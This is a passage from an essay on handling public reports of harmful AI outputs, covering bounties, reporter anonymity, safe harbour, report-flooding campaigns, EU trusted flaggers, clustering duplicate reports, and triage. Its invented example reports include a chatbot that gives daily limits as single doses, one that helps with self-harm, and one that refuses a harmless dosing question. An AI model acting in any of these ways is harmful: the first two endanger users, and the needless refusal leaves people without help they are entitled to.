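A status update can also be too vague to help. The charity e-Enfance runs 3018, France's national helpline for young people facing online abuse. Its *Transparency Report 2025* (2026) says that Snapchat, Roblox and Yubo sometimes told the charity they had taken appropriate measures without saying which, so the helpline had nothing to tell the victim. But an update that explains how a filter works also helps people who want to get around it. For AI reports, a reasonable compromise is to state the result and leave out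 the method. The update can say that the team saw the failure and changed the model, saw it and decided to leave the model alone, or couldn't reproduce it. If the team couldn't reproduce it, the update should also explain that rare failures often don't recur and that nobody thinks the reporter made it up.

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025), a paper about collecting reports on AI systems from the public, raises but does not answer the question of whether people would report more if they could see that others had the same problem. A visible count might reassure someone in Brooks's position, but it would also let anyone organising a campaign track its progress.

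### Credit, cash and priority

Public credit costs almost nothing and suits researchers, who build careers on their findings. It does nothing for a woman reporting a fake nude of herself, and naming her would be cruel. Credit also favours newsworthy discoveries. It is unknown whether credit encourages reporting as well as money does. *Does incentivization promote sharing "true" content online?* describes an Indian experiment in which social and financial rewards had about the same effect, but on sharing factual posts rather than reporting harm.

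Cash rewards attract skilled people who would otherwise work on something else, and steer them towards whatever the company pays for. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, some companies pay for reports of security flaws, but few strongly encourage safety research. A bounty also gives people a reason to split one flaw into several reports, hold back discoveries until the price rises, or submit machine-written reports in bulk. Paying for incidents would be worse, because it would reward people for getting someone hurt. A safety bounty should pay for flaws, once per underlying cause, and leave compensation for victims to a separate process.

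Giving priority to people with a good reporting record saves reviewers time. Most people Zhang and colleagues asked about a "super-flagger" status liked the idea, though some would have given it to celebrities and politicians because of their large audiences. But victims usually report only once in their lives, so they have no record. Connections can also be mistaken for merit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved access to the company's programmes.

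### Anonymity

One participant in the interview study received abusive private messages from the owner of an account she had criticised and flagged. People who report AI outputs may face retaliation from an employer whose chatbot gave illegal advice, or from a classmate who made a reported image. European data protection authorities advise platforms not to require people who report illegal content to identify themselves unless it is strictly necessary. Some respondents welcomed this advice in the consultation summarised by the authorities' board, the EDPB (2026).

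A conversation full of personal details can identify the person reporting it even if their name is left out. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors don't see usernames and OpenAI tries to remove personal information, but the company acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. These contractors work on improving the model and don't handle reports, but a user who has read about them may wonder who will read a report about a night when they felt suicidal. Companies should state on the reporting form who will read it.

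Anonymity makes it harder for an operator to ask follow-up questions and easier for people to abuse the system. A private code that lets reporters return to check the status and answer questions solves much of the first problem. GitHub, which hosts software projects, has a sensible rule in its bug bounty for sharing reports with others. It may pass non-identifying details to an affected third party, but only after telling the researcher and getting a commitment from the recipient.

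### When the reporter provoked the output

Someone who reports a harmful answer also gives the developer the prompt that produced it, and that prompt may break the terms of service. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, justification or a chance to appeal. A suspension stops the researcher's work and makes others more cautious. Some choose milder tests, for example with text instead of disturbing images, and so miss worse failures. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for protection, according to Stanford HAI.

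Longpre and colleagues proposed a *safe harbour*, a promise not to sue people who follow certain rules (the legal half) or ban their accounts (the technical half). They suggested that companies either let universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The follow-up proposal, summarised in Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), pairs this protection with duties to do no harm to users, safeguard privacy and report responsibly.

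Good-faith researchers now have some legal protection. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* quotes HackerOne's chief legal officer as saying the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published its own safe harbour in January 2026. Companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms and support researchers whom third parties pursue (HackerOne, 2026, press release). The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so someone testing Claude inside the code editor Cursor may need the same promise from two companies.

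These rules protect people who set out to test. Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, defines good faith as testing for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability, with no more intrusion than is needed to prove it. A teenager who asked for ways to hurt herself, got them and was frightened enough to report it did not have that purpose, and neither did a man who tried a jailbreak out of curiosity. Both have evidence the developer needs, and both have reason to think they will lose their accounts if they report it.

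Aviation's NASA-run reporting system has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. NASA removes the names from pilots' reports and returns a stamped strip to each pilot as proof of filing. The Federal Aviation Administration generally imposes no penalty for a violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, did not commit it deliberately and has no other violation on record in the previous five years. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a strong motive to report quickly, and the regulator learns about mistakes it would otherwise never have seen.

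An AI developer can't copy the condition about deliberate acts, because testers provoke failures on purpose. Its amnesty rule would have to settle at least these points:

- **Who:** anyone who reports, with or without an institution or a research purpose.
- **What the company gives up:** suspending, restricting or suing the reporter over the prompts in the reported conversation. Other conduct on the account stays open to penalties.
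- **What remains punishable:** using the output against someone, spreading it, breaking into other people's accounts or data, and any attempt to produce CSAM.
- **Accounts already suspended:** the owner can still file a report, and a person reads it before the suspension becomes final.
- **Danger to life:** staff may still contact emergency services, and the form says so in advance.
- **Publication:** the reporter may publish after an agreed date. Anthropic's terms already support public disclosure and ask only to coordinate the timing.

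Someone could abuse an amnesty for reporters by extracting dangerous instructions, keeping them and filing a report to avoid punishment. A developer can limit this by protecting the first demonstration of a flaw and withdrawing protection from anyone who goes on collecting the same material. Some bad actors will still be protected, but they already had the instructions when they reported, and without the amnesty the developer might not have known that its model was giving them out.

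### False reports and campaigns

People can also use flagging to attack others. Zhang and colleagues heard about activists who lost their accounts after hostile groups reported them for spam. They also cite two studies of fans, one of Weibo, the Chinese social network, where fans openly organised to report posts critical of their favourite celebrities, and one of Taylor Swift's fans, who reported pornographic deepfakes of her on X. The two campaigns could look alike to a platform, because each could produce thousands of reports in a short time, many from people who had read the same call to action. Even honest reporters sometimes flag on request, and one interviewee admitted that he might flag a post without looking at it if a friend asked.

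A private chat is a poor target for such a campaign because outsiders can't see it. Shared conversations and chatbots that users build and publish are much easier to attack. Competitors could also file reports about one another's models with public databases, to make their rivals look worse in charts of incidents per company. A campaign could even affect the model itself if the developer trains on feedback, as Anthropic says it may. A few thousand people who mark accurate answers about abortion as harmful could in principle nudge the model towards refusing the subject, without any visible deletion for others to complain about.

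The simplest defence is a *rate limit*, a cap on how much one sender can report in a given time. It stops crude spam, but it also blocks people with a lot to report. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026) found in *There is literally zero funding* that Meta accepted at most 20 web addresses per submission, even from expert organisations. Another platform accepted ten, through a link that expired after an hour. Under Meta's limit, a helpline that finds fake images of one girl at 60 addresses has to file three submissions. A cap that applies only to unverified senders, and that a reviewer can quickly lift, does less damage.

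*Reputation weights* give more influence to people whose earlier reports proved right. The crude version divides confirmed reports by all reports, so one early mistake gives a newcomer a score of zero. A fairer score starts everyone at the average and moves slowly:

score = (c + k × m) / (n + k)

Reviewers have decided *n* of the person's reports and confirmed *c* of them, *m* is the average confirmation rate for all reporters, and *k* sets how much evidence it takes to move the score. With *m* = 0.4 and *k* = 10, a newcomer starts at 0.40 and drops only to 0.36 after one rejection. Someone with 40 confirmed reports out of 50 reaches 0.73.

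The formula is fair only if the decisions that go into it are fair. If the system counts a report as false whenever a reviewer couldn't reproduce the failure, it penalizes the people who find rare failures. Only proven fabrication or obvious nonsense should count against anyone. Brooks had already sent out false alarms about his discovery by the time he had something true to report, so he would have done badly under a stricter rule.

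The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to warn people who frequently send manifestly unfounded notices, and then to suspend processing of their notices for a reasonable period. The platform must consider the share of notices that are unfounded, how serious they are and, where possible, the sender's intention. The warning matters as much as the suspension, because many people who send useless reports have misunderstood the form.

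The most important defence against organised reporting campaigns is to impose no penalty based only on the number of reports. A thousand reports may be a reason to review something sooner, but a person should review it before the operator removes a published chatbot or changes a model. That delay hurts real victims, who suffer more the longer an image stays up, so an operator might hide an alleged intimate image immediately and restore it if the claim fails. Some people will misuse this too, but a wrongly hidden image is easier to put right than one that has spread through a school.

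### Trusted flaggers in the European Union

The European Union gives some reporters priority by law. Under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can designate an organisation as a *trusted flagger* for particular kinds of illegal content. Candidates must show expertise, independence from platforms and accuracy. Online platforms must then handle the organisation's notices first and decide on them without undue delay, but can reject them. The regulator can suspend or revoke the status if the notices are poor. There were 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). They include child protection hotlines, consumer groups and private anti-piracy firms.

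Platforms had similar arrangements before the law, and many still do. A Commission study found 47 voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms (Radel-Cormann, 2026, in *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines*). Platforms and charities often chose the schemes' members by reputation.

Trusted flaggers must publish annual reports on the notices they send, the types of illegal content and what platforms did about them, as the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under DSA* explains. e-Enfance, the first French organisation to receive the status, made 4,150 removal requests in 2025. Only 1,946 of them fell under Article 22. Another 2,199 concerned material in private messaging services, which the scheme doesn't cover. The main results for individual platforms were:

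| Platform | Notices | Removals | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 1,021 | 845 | 83% |
| Instagram | 326 | 181 | 56% |
| Snapchat | 227 | 97 | 43% |
| X | 65 | 15 | 23% |
| Blogger | 63 | 34 | 54% |
| YouTube | 52 | 18 | 35% |
| Discord | 44 | 20 | 45% |
| Telegram | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| Roblox | 7 | 0 | 0% |

e-Enfance gives Blogger's removal rate as 70%, which does not match its counts. Together these platforms removed about two thirds of what e-Enfance reported, but without TikTok the share falls below half. X answered every notice but removed less than a quarter of the content, so a high response rate does not mean a high removal rate. Nobody independent checked the notices, so some of the refusals may have been correct.

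The other French report gives much better figures. Point de Contact, a hotline for illegal content, received 122,317 reports in 2025, classified 45,086 pieces of content as illegal and saw 97% removed (INHOPE, *Point de Contact Publishes 2025 Transparency Report*, 2026). For intimate images shared without consent, the rate was only 64%. Much of the gap between the two organisations probably comes from the kinds of content they report. A platform can recognise some illegal material on sight, but it often has to take somebody's word that a picture is private or that a joke is part of a bullying campaign. The hotline also filtered reports heavily before notifying platforms, classifying about 37 items as illegal for every 100 reports it received.

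Trusted flaggers' legal priority does not guarantee that platforms handle their notices faster in practice. e-Enfance describes six levels of service. At the top, Meta, TikTok, Discord and eBay have portals that recognise the sender's status and track each notice. Lower down, Twitch and Temu offer only a general form that doesn't mention trusted flaggers, so their notices may end up among ordinary user reports. A few sites have no working channel.

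The work also takes a lot of staff time. e-Enfance spends 60 to 75 minutes on each report, which comes to roughly 2,000 to 2,400 hours for its Article 22 notices alone. Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed people from seven trusted flaggers and found that the status had brought more work but no money. One organisation had spent more than 200 hours on its application. Some couldn't find their own notices in the EU's public database of moderation decisions. One had sent dozens and saw perhaps fewer than ten. Platforms may be recording removals as breaches of their own terms, which would hide the trusted flagger's part. Causes without a well-staffed organisation behind them may get no trusted flagger.

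Trusted flagger status also attracts political attention. Critics in Germany have called trusted flaggers an opinion police, and heise online's *Digital Services Act* counted only four there. In October 2026 the Commission proposed that Frontex, the EU's border agency, seek the status and also be able to ask national authorities to order removals. Jahangir reports that 28 rights organisations objected that platforms would treat a notice from such a body as an order. The Commission's own draft guidelines, published in May, advise against giving the status to authorities that can issue removal orders. Frontex could only request them, but critics argue that the proposal still goes against the guidelines.

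Article 22 binds online platforms, but the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so under that designation nobody's reports about ChatGPT answers get priority. A developer can still set up a voluntary scheme. Child-safety hotlines, suicide prevention charities and groups such as the Human Line would be natural first members. They would get a tracked portal, no low cap on submissions and some payment for their time. The payment should come through an independent fund, since a charity that depends on a developer's money may hesitate to report that developer's failures. Reviewers should also keep time for people like Brooks, who write on their own behalf and would otherwise wait even longer.

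## Grouping reports of the same failure

If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to thousands of people, a few dozen may report it, each in different words. Reviewers who take those reports one at a time will investigate the same problem repeatedly and may never notice how common it is. Grouping the reports lets them investigate once and reply to everyone who reported the problem. Fact-checkers have a similar step, called *claim matching*, in which they look for messages that the same fact-check can be used to answer, even when the wording or language differs.

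### The 2019 Indian election tipline

The best-documented example is a WhatsApp tipline that PROTO, an Indian social enterprise, ran with Meedan's software during the 2019 general election. *Tiplines to uncover misinformation on encrypted platforms* (Kazemi, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) analyses the messages the tipline received from March to June.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages received | 157,995 |
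| Different texts, images and links | 82,676 |
| Different texts | 37,823 |
| Clusters of texts with nearly the same meaning | 20,856 |
| Clusters with at least five different texts | 559 |
| Clusters of that size with a checkable claim | 257 |

A journalist who had fact-checked during the election read samples from the 559 larger clusters and found a checkable claim in 257 of them. Those 257 clusters covered 9,604 messages, so each fact-check could have answered about 37 messages on average. The largest cluster contained false advice for voters whose names were missing from the electoral roll. People sent this advice 2,121 times, in 213 wordings and five languages.

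Another 177 clusters held messages to the tipline, such as questions about an earlier submission, 114 held advertising or spam, and 11 combined unrelated messages. (The paper gives 231 as the number of clusters without a checkable claim, but 177 and 114 add up to 291, and only 291 fits the total of 559.) A pipeline for reports of harmful AI outputs will also get follow-up questions, and it should attach them to the sender's earlier report so that they aren't mistaken for new failures.

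The researchers also had messages from more than 5,000 public WhatsApp groups that discussed politics. Of the images shared more than 100 times in those groups, 67% had also reached the tipline, compared with 23% of the texts. Published Indian fact-checks matched only 12 of 119 popular texts. Some of the gap between images and texts may come from the matching, since people can edit a text more easily than a picture, and every missed match is counted as a message that the tipline never received.

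About 80% of the most-shared tenth of images appeared on the tipline before they appeared in the public groups, compared with about half of all images. On average, half of the messages in a cluster about the same claim arrived within 5 hours and 90% within 128 hours, a little over five days. Checking a new claim takes a couple of days, so most people who send in a rumour will have done so before an answer exists, and the tipline has to reply to all of them later.

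The study has several limits. An election is an unusually busy time, and public political groups may differ from private chats. The researchers had no data on the fact-checks that people received, and three of the five authors had ties to Meedan. For AI reports, the most important limit is that nobody read the 20,297 clusters with fewer than five different texts. Fact-checkers can reasonably ignore a rumour that hardly anyone repeats, but someone needs to read a report of a chatbot encouraging a suicide even if it is the only one.

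### Matching images and text

For images, the researchers used a *perceptual hash*, a short code that depends on what a picture looks like. Saving a picture in another format changes the file completely but barely changes its perceptual hash. They used PDQ, which Facebook had built to detect harmful content and released to the public in *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019).

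PDQ first shrinks a picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels and converts it to greyscale, then smooths it and reduces it to 64 by 64. A mathematical transform separates the broad pattern of light and dark from the fine detail, and PDQ keeps 256 numbers that describe the broad pattern. According to the documentation for one version of the software on pkg.go.dev, each number becomes 1 if it is above the median and 0 otherwise. The result is a 256-bit code. The tipline paper gives the length as 64, but Meta's own description confirms 256.

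To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions where their codes differ. Unrelated pictures would differ in about half, or 128. PDQ's documentation recommends treating two pictures as a match if they differ in 31 positions or fewer. The tipline researchers used almost the same limit, which sorted their 34,655 different pictures into 23,597 groups.

Text needs another method, because two people can make the same claim without sharing a word. A language model turns each message into an *embedding*, a long list of numbers that works like a position on a map, with similar meanings close together. A multilingual model can put a Hindi message next to its English equivalent. The usual measure of closeness between embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

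similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means that they have little in common. The tipline researchers grouped texts as follows:

1. The model calculates the embedding of a new message.
2. The software finds the most similar earlier message.
3. If the similarity is at least 0.9, the new message joins that message's cluster.
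4. Otherwise, it starts a new cluster.

Adding a report to a cluster whenever it closely matches one member is fast and doesn't require knowing the number of clusters in advance. But if B resembles A and C resembles B, all three end up together, even if A and C have little in common. *MultiClaimNet* (Panchendrarajan, Míguez and Zubiaga, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. A message that makes two claims can join two unrelated clusters, and a missing link can split one cluster in two. People who complain about AI often mention several problems at once, so intake should separate "it invented a dose and then it insulted me" into two entries with the same reporter before matching.

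### How often matching fails

Kazemi, Gaffney and colleagues (2021), in *Claim Matching Beyond English to Scale Global Fact-Checking*, tested the text method on 2,343 pairs of messages and fact-checks in five languages. They measured *precision*, the share of proposed matches that were right, and *recall*, the share of real matches that the software found. The F1 score combines the two and runs from 0 to 1. The best F1 across all five languages was 0.73, at a threshold of 0.90. The best threshold was 0.78 for English (F1 of 0.88) and 0.96 for Tamil (F1 of 0.57), so one threshold for every language is a poor compromise. Matching was also weaker in some smaller languages.

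The researchers read 89 of the method's errors, of which 65 were missed matches and 24 were false matches. Sixteen of the false matches were pairs that shared some claims but not others. Their data also included a harder kind of pair, in which two messages had almost identical wording but warned about different fake pictures. One picture was of India's prime minister and the other was of a cricketer, so the messages needed separate fact-checks.

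These scores look much worse than those for the election tipline, where the journalist judged 98% of the larger clusters consistent. However, the journalist saw only three messages from each cluster and could spot wrong merges but not wrong splits. At least one rumour, about the tick marks on WhatsApp messages, was wrongly split into two clusters.

Newer systems do better, especially at drawing up a shortlist. In a 2025 competition, teams built systems to list ten earlier fact-checks that might apply to a social media post. Peng, Moro and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 7*, report that the best system's list included a correct fact-check for 96% of posts when the post and the fact-check were in the same language, and for 86% when the languages could differ. The figures for a standard keyword search on English translations were 81% and 60%.

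Making a shortlist is easier than merging reports, because a person still chooses from the list. The competition also used only posts with a known match. A report of a new failure has no match, but the software will still list ten candidates, and a tired reviewer may pick one.

*Claim2Vec* (Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga, 2026) tested automatic grouping on 42,400 claims in 64 languages. Training the software on 28,000 pairs of matching claims reduced wrong splits from 8,474 to 6,383 and wrong merges from 3,495 to 3,258. Language models produced the answer key, so some of these errors may be mistakes in the key. A reporting pipeline gains such training pairs every time a reviewer confirms a merge. The choice of clustering method also matters. HDBSCAN, a popular method, did respectably on two sets of about 1,200 claims but no better than chance on the full 42,400, so a successful trial on a small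 sample doesn't show that a method will work at full scale.

Splitting up reports of the same failure wastes reviewers' time and makes the problem look smaller than it is. Merging reports of different failures can be much worse, because it can hide a report about someone in danger inside a case that staff have already answered. The threshold for merging reports automatically should therefore be higher than the threshold for suggesting a merge. In 2021, the tool that Kazemi and colleagues supplied to more than 12 fact-checking organisations grouped texts automatically above a similarity of 0.95 and left people to confirm or reject weaker matches. A pipeline for AI harm reports can use the same rule, but a person should read every report of serious harm, however confident the software is.

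### Why AI failures need different groups

Rumours are fairly easy to match because people copy them. Chatbot failures are harder to match because a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the people who report it describe different conversations. Image matching also relies on copies. PDQ, which converts an image into a code, can find copies of one fake nude at 60 web addresses, and helplines can compare the codes without sharing the picture. But if an image generator makes fake nudes of 60 different women, the pictures won't match, even though a single missing safeguard may have allowed all of them.

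Text matching works well on news stories about AI. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) used it to match reports in the AI Incident Database to the incidents they described. The right incident was among the first three suggestions for 98% of the test reports, or 77% when the software saw only the headline. But the database groups reports by event, and news stories about one event usually share names, places and companies. Reports from two strangers who got the same bad advice about a medicine would not share these details. The researchers also acknowledge that their method ignores causes and the system's technical details.

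Grouping very similar incidents as *variants* of one incident suits chatbots better. The database's editors proposed this in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) because indexing every incident separately takes time. Variants have similar causes, harms and AI systems but don't need to involve the same people or events.

Grouping reports by cause is difficult at the start, because reporters rarely know the cause. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic eventually found three overlapping bugs in its infrastructure, each with different symptoms on different platforms. The company said they had produced a "confusing mix of reports" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025). Willison (2025) quotes the company as saying that running Claude on three makes of chip added to the complexity, and that its own privacy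 rules made the complaints harder to investigate.

A similar case occurred the following spring with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about a month of complaints to three separate changes. One was meant to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive (Willison, 2026). Each change affected different users at different times, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), and none of them altered the model itself. A pipeline that sorted these complaints only by model version would have grouped all three problems together.

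The Claude complaints were about quality rather than harm, but they show which details a grouping system needs. A workable scheme would compare four things:

- **System:** the model version, and also the product, the access route and the date.
- **Request:** the kind of help the user wanted, such as the dose of a medicine.
- **Failure:** what the AI system did wrong, in one plain sentence.
- **Harm:** the kind of harm that happened or could have happened. Its severity is a separate field, because the same failure can frighten one person and kill another.

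A language model can draft these entries from the report and the attached conversation, and a reviewer can correct them. The software then compares the failure sentences instead of the reporters' words, which removes much of the irrelevant detail. Many entries will be incomplete. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. An "unknown" should therefore not block a match or count as evidence for one.

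The scheme adds work, and the drafting model may introduce errors by misreading a conversation. The published tests used fact-checks, social media posts and news stories, so an operator would have to test it on its own reports before relying on it.

### Six reports

Suppose a developer receives these six reports about its chatbot in one day. All of them are invented.

| | Report | Version | Request | Failure |
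|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "It told me to take a whole day's paracetamol at once." | 5 | Dose of a medicine | Gives the daily limit as a single dose |
| 2 | "Our pharmacist was horrified by the ibuprofen advice it gave me for my daughter." | Unknown | Dose of a medicine | Gives the daily limit as a single dose |
| 3 | "I drank the cough syrup as the chat said and ended up in hospital." (in Spanish) | 5 | Dose of a medicine | Gives the daily limit as a single dose |
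| 4 | "I said I wanted to die and it told me how much paracetamol to take." | 5 | Self-harm | Helps instead of directing the user to support |
| 5 | "It helped my sister write goodbye letters to all of us." | 4 | Self-harm | Helps instead of directing the user to support |
| 6 | "It refuses to tell me how much paracetamol to take for a headache." | 5 | Dose of a medicine | Refuses a harmless question |

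The failure in reports 2 and 3 is clear only from the attached conversations. Software that compares the reporters' words identifies three messages about how much paracetamol to take. If the similarity is 0.92 between reports 1 and 4, 0.91 between 1 and 6, and 0.78 between 1 and 3, a threshold of 0.9 puts reports 1, 4 and 6 in one cluster and leaves the other three ungrouped.

Merging report 4 into that cluster would be wrong and dangerous, because the person who wrote it may then get a standard message about checking the packet. Report 6 doesn't belong there either, because it describes nearly the opposite failure from report 1. Making the chatbot more cautious about doses could fix the failure in report 1 and worsen the one in report 6.

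Separating reports 1, 2 and 3 is a wrong split, because the developer sees an odd answer about paracetamol, an angry parent and someone in hospital, and misses that the chatbot confuses daily limits with single doses. No threshold can fix this, since any threshold low enough to join 1 and 3 also lets in 4 and 6.

Grouping by request, failure and harm puts reports 1, 2 and 3 in one case, reports 4 and 5 in a second, and report 6 in a third. It is better to allow different versions in the same case and count the reports for each version. If every report in a case had to have the same version, report 2 would not fit in any case. Report 5 would also be separated from report 4, and nobody would notice that the new version still had an old problem.

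The new groups could still be wrong. A reviewer might discover that in report 3 the chatbot had copied the dose from a badly translated web page, while in reports 1 and 2 the model had made the mistake by itself. The developer would then need two fixes, much as Anthropic needed three for what looked to many users like one decline in quality. The reports can stay in one case for replies and ranking while engineers work on two sub-cases.

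### What a merged case must keep

Software often deletes all but one copy of a duplicated item. On the Indian tipline, 7,068 of the 9,604 messages with checkable claims were exact copies of others, so deleting them would have removed about three quarters of the evidence about which rumours were spreading.

A case should therefore keep a count of its reports, with the date and version of each, because priority decisions and statistical tests for unusual increases depend on that count. It should count reporters separately, since 30 messages from one angry user mean something different from 30 messages from 30 users. It must also keep the original reports. Of the six above, only report 3 mentions a hospital, so a reviewer who saw only report 1 as the representative of its case would not know that anyone had been hurt.

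The case also needs an address for every reporter, not just the first, or the private code of anyone who reported anonymously. The person in report 3 may be able to say how much syrup they drank, and all three reporters need to know that the advice was wrong.

Addresses also help staff undo mistakes. If the software stores a merge as a link between intact reports, a reviewer can take report 4 out of the paracetamol case, see which standard reply its author received and contact that person at once. Staff may not be able to tell who got the wrong reply if the software has combined the records into one.

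The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and credits the person who first reported it. It originally left out titles because descriptions change as people learn more (McGregor, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, 2020), but it has since added them. Reporting pipelines can use the same kind of number. A short working title still helps reviewers, but a title like "paracetamol problem" would mislead them about a case that also includes ibuprofen and cough syrup.

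Closed cases must still accept reports. In the claims that Panchendrarajan and colleagues collected, half of the repeats came within 1.6 days of the first appearance, but a quarter came after more than 29 days. A late repeat of a rumour needs only the old answer, but a report about an AI conversation after the fix may mean that the fix didn't work or that a new version has brought the problem back. Such a report should reopen the case instead of just adding to its count.

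Counts from different organisations are harder to combine. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* found similar claims at several fact-checking organisations, but no user who had sent checked claims to more than one. Adding up those organisations' counts would therefore rarely have counted anyone twice. People who report AI harms may behave differently. Brooks told his story to OpenAI, Reddit, a newspaper and a court, so a simple total would count him four times.

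## Deciding which reports are read first

Once a pipeline has grouped its reports into cases, someone has to choose which case to open first. This is hard even for people who take it very seriously, such as those who handle reports to the CyberTipline, the American hotline for child sexual exploitation. US law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the hotline. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs it, works out where the people involved are and passes the reports to the police.

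### Two reports that look the same

*The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 people who deal with the hotline, including police officers, platform staff, prosecutors and defence lawyers. Officers had far too many reports and couldn't tell which ones mattered. An officer might have two reports, each about someone who uploaded a single illegal image, with nothing to indicate which one leads nowhere and which would reveal that the uploader is abusing a child. One single-image report led to five arrests, including that of a man who was selling his own son for abuse. An officer said many of his big cases came from single-file reports with the lowest priority rating.

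These stories show that the ranking fails, but not how often. Nobody knows what share of reports would lead to an abuser if the police investigated them all. Estimates of the share that now lead to an arrest range from 5% to 7.6%. Officers fell back on experience and looked for familiar names, such as those of registered sex offenders, teachers and firefighters. One interviewee thought unknown people might deserve more attention, because the police don't know how dangerous they are.

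Platforms often had information that would have helped but left it out:

- **Location.** Some platforms sent the internet address from the user's last login, or even from registration ten years earlier, instead of the one used for the upload.
- **Context.** An investigator gave the example of an image sent with the words "I am going to do this to your sports team". The same image with a threat against a child needs a very different response.
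- **Time zone.** Many platforms gave the time of the incident but didn't know that the police also needed the time zone.
- **The "Potential Meme" box.** People share some illegal images as jokes or in outrage. If the platform ticks this box, the police can usually ignore the report. Otherwise an officer has to close it by hand, which takes about 15 minutes for three reports in the example given by Grossman, Pfefferkorn and Shah (2024), in *Challenges in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*.
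- **The "File Viewed by Company" box.** Because of court rulings, NCMEC doesn't open a file unless the platform indicates that its staff have viewed it or that it is public, and the police often get a warrant first. In 2023, 40% of the usable reports with attachments that went to the main police task forces had no such file. Some officers went to the trouble of getting a warrant and found a meme.

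Platforms did not tell the police what they suspected. One platform sent a list of password changes, and an officer guessed from it that someone had hacked the account. He would have set such reports aside if the platform had told him it also suspected hacking. Platform staff worried that sharing a wrong guess could damage a prosecution. Grossman and colleagues favour sharing such guesses with a clear warning that they need checking. A form for AI reports could have a separate field for them.

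### Why platforms report too much

A platform that fails to report an illegal image risks a large fine and a public scandal, but it risks much less by reporting a legal one. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, the maximum fine for a first failure is $600,000, or $850,000 for the largest platforms. Suppose that filing a report costs $1 and missing an illegal image costs $600,000. It is then cheaper to report anything with more than a 1 in 600,000 chance of being illegal, and the police have to read it. A platform also can't get an assurance that an image is legal. One employee told the researchers, "No one blesses you and says you've done what you need to do."

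Fear of blame also affects urgency labels. Officers complained that platforms gave high priority to sextortion, in which someone blackmails a victim with nude images. The officers put other work aside, then found that the blackmailer was probably in West Africa, where they couldn't arrest him. Some suspected that platforms wanted to shift the blame to police if the victim came to harm. But victims of sextortion have killed themselves, so these cases are urgent for anyone who can reach the family, even if a detective can't arrest the blackmailer. An urgency label should therefore include the action needed.

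Liability can also make organisations reluctant to receive reports. In one case, a task force received a report six months before the suspect, the abused children's foster parent, was arrested. The resulting lawsuit was settled for $10.5 million. Some local police forces have left the task force network, and Grossman and colleagues heard that fear of similar lawsuits was one reason.

An AI developer that fears lawsuits may mark every mention of suicide as urgent, until reviewers stop taking the label seriously. It can guard against this by tracking what share of each team's urgent labels were justified and discussing the results with the team. Punishing people for a single reasonable misjudgement would encourage them to mark more reports as urgent.

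### What has improved since 2024

Platforms once had to keep reported material for only 90 days, and it was often gone by the time a local officer had a warrant. The REPORT Act extended this to a year. According to *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Pfefferkorn, 2024), an industry group also published a free guide to filling in the form in July 2024. But the REPORT Act also required platforms to report online enticement and child sex trafficking, which gave the police more reports to sort.

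In September 2025, Meta and NCMEC introduced a lower-priority category for reports of sexual messages without aggravating factors. These reports were supposed to bypass the task forces, but a coding error at NCMEC kept sending them to the task forces until at least January 2026. Meta (2026) told the Senate that fixing the error cut the number of non-CSAM reports reaching the task forces by about 45%. Operators should check where reports labelled low-priority actually go, because the label saves no time if the software doesn't route them differently.

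Missing fields remained a problem. Only 4% of the dating app Grindr's reports in 2025 included any location, down from 35% a year earlier, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*. Even among the reports Grindr marked as high priority, 93% had no location (The Washington Times, 2026). The committee opened an inquiry into eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC judged that all eight had significantly improved their reports (Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley’s Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*). For example, xAI resubmitted old reports with fuller user details and began including the prompts behind generated images where relevant.

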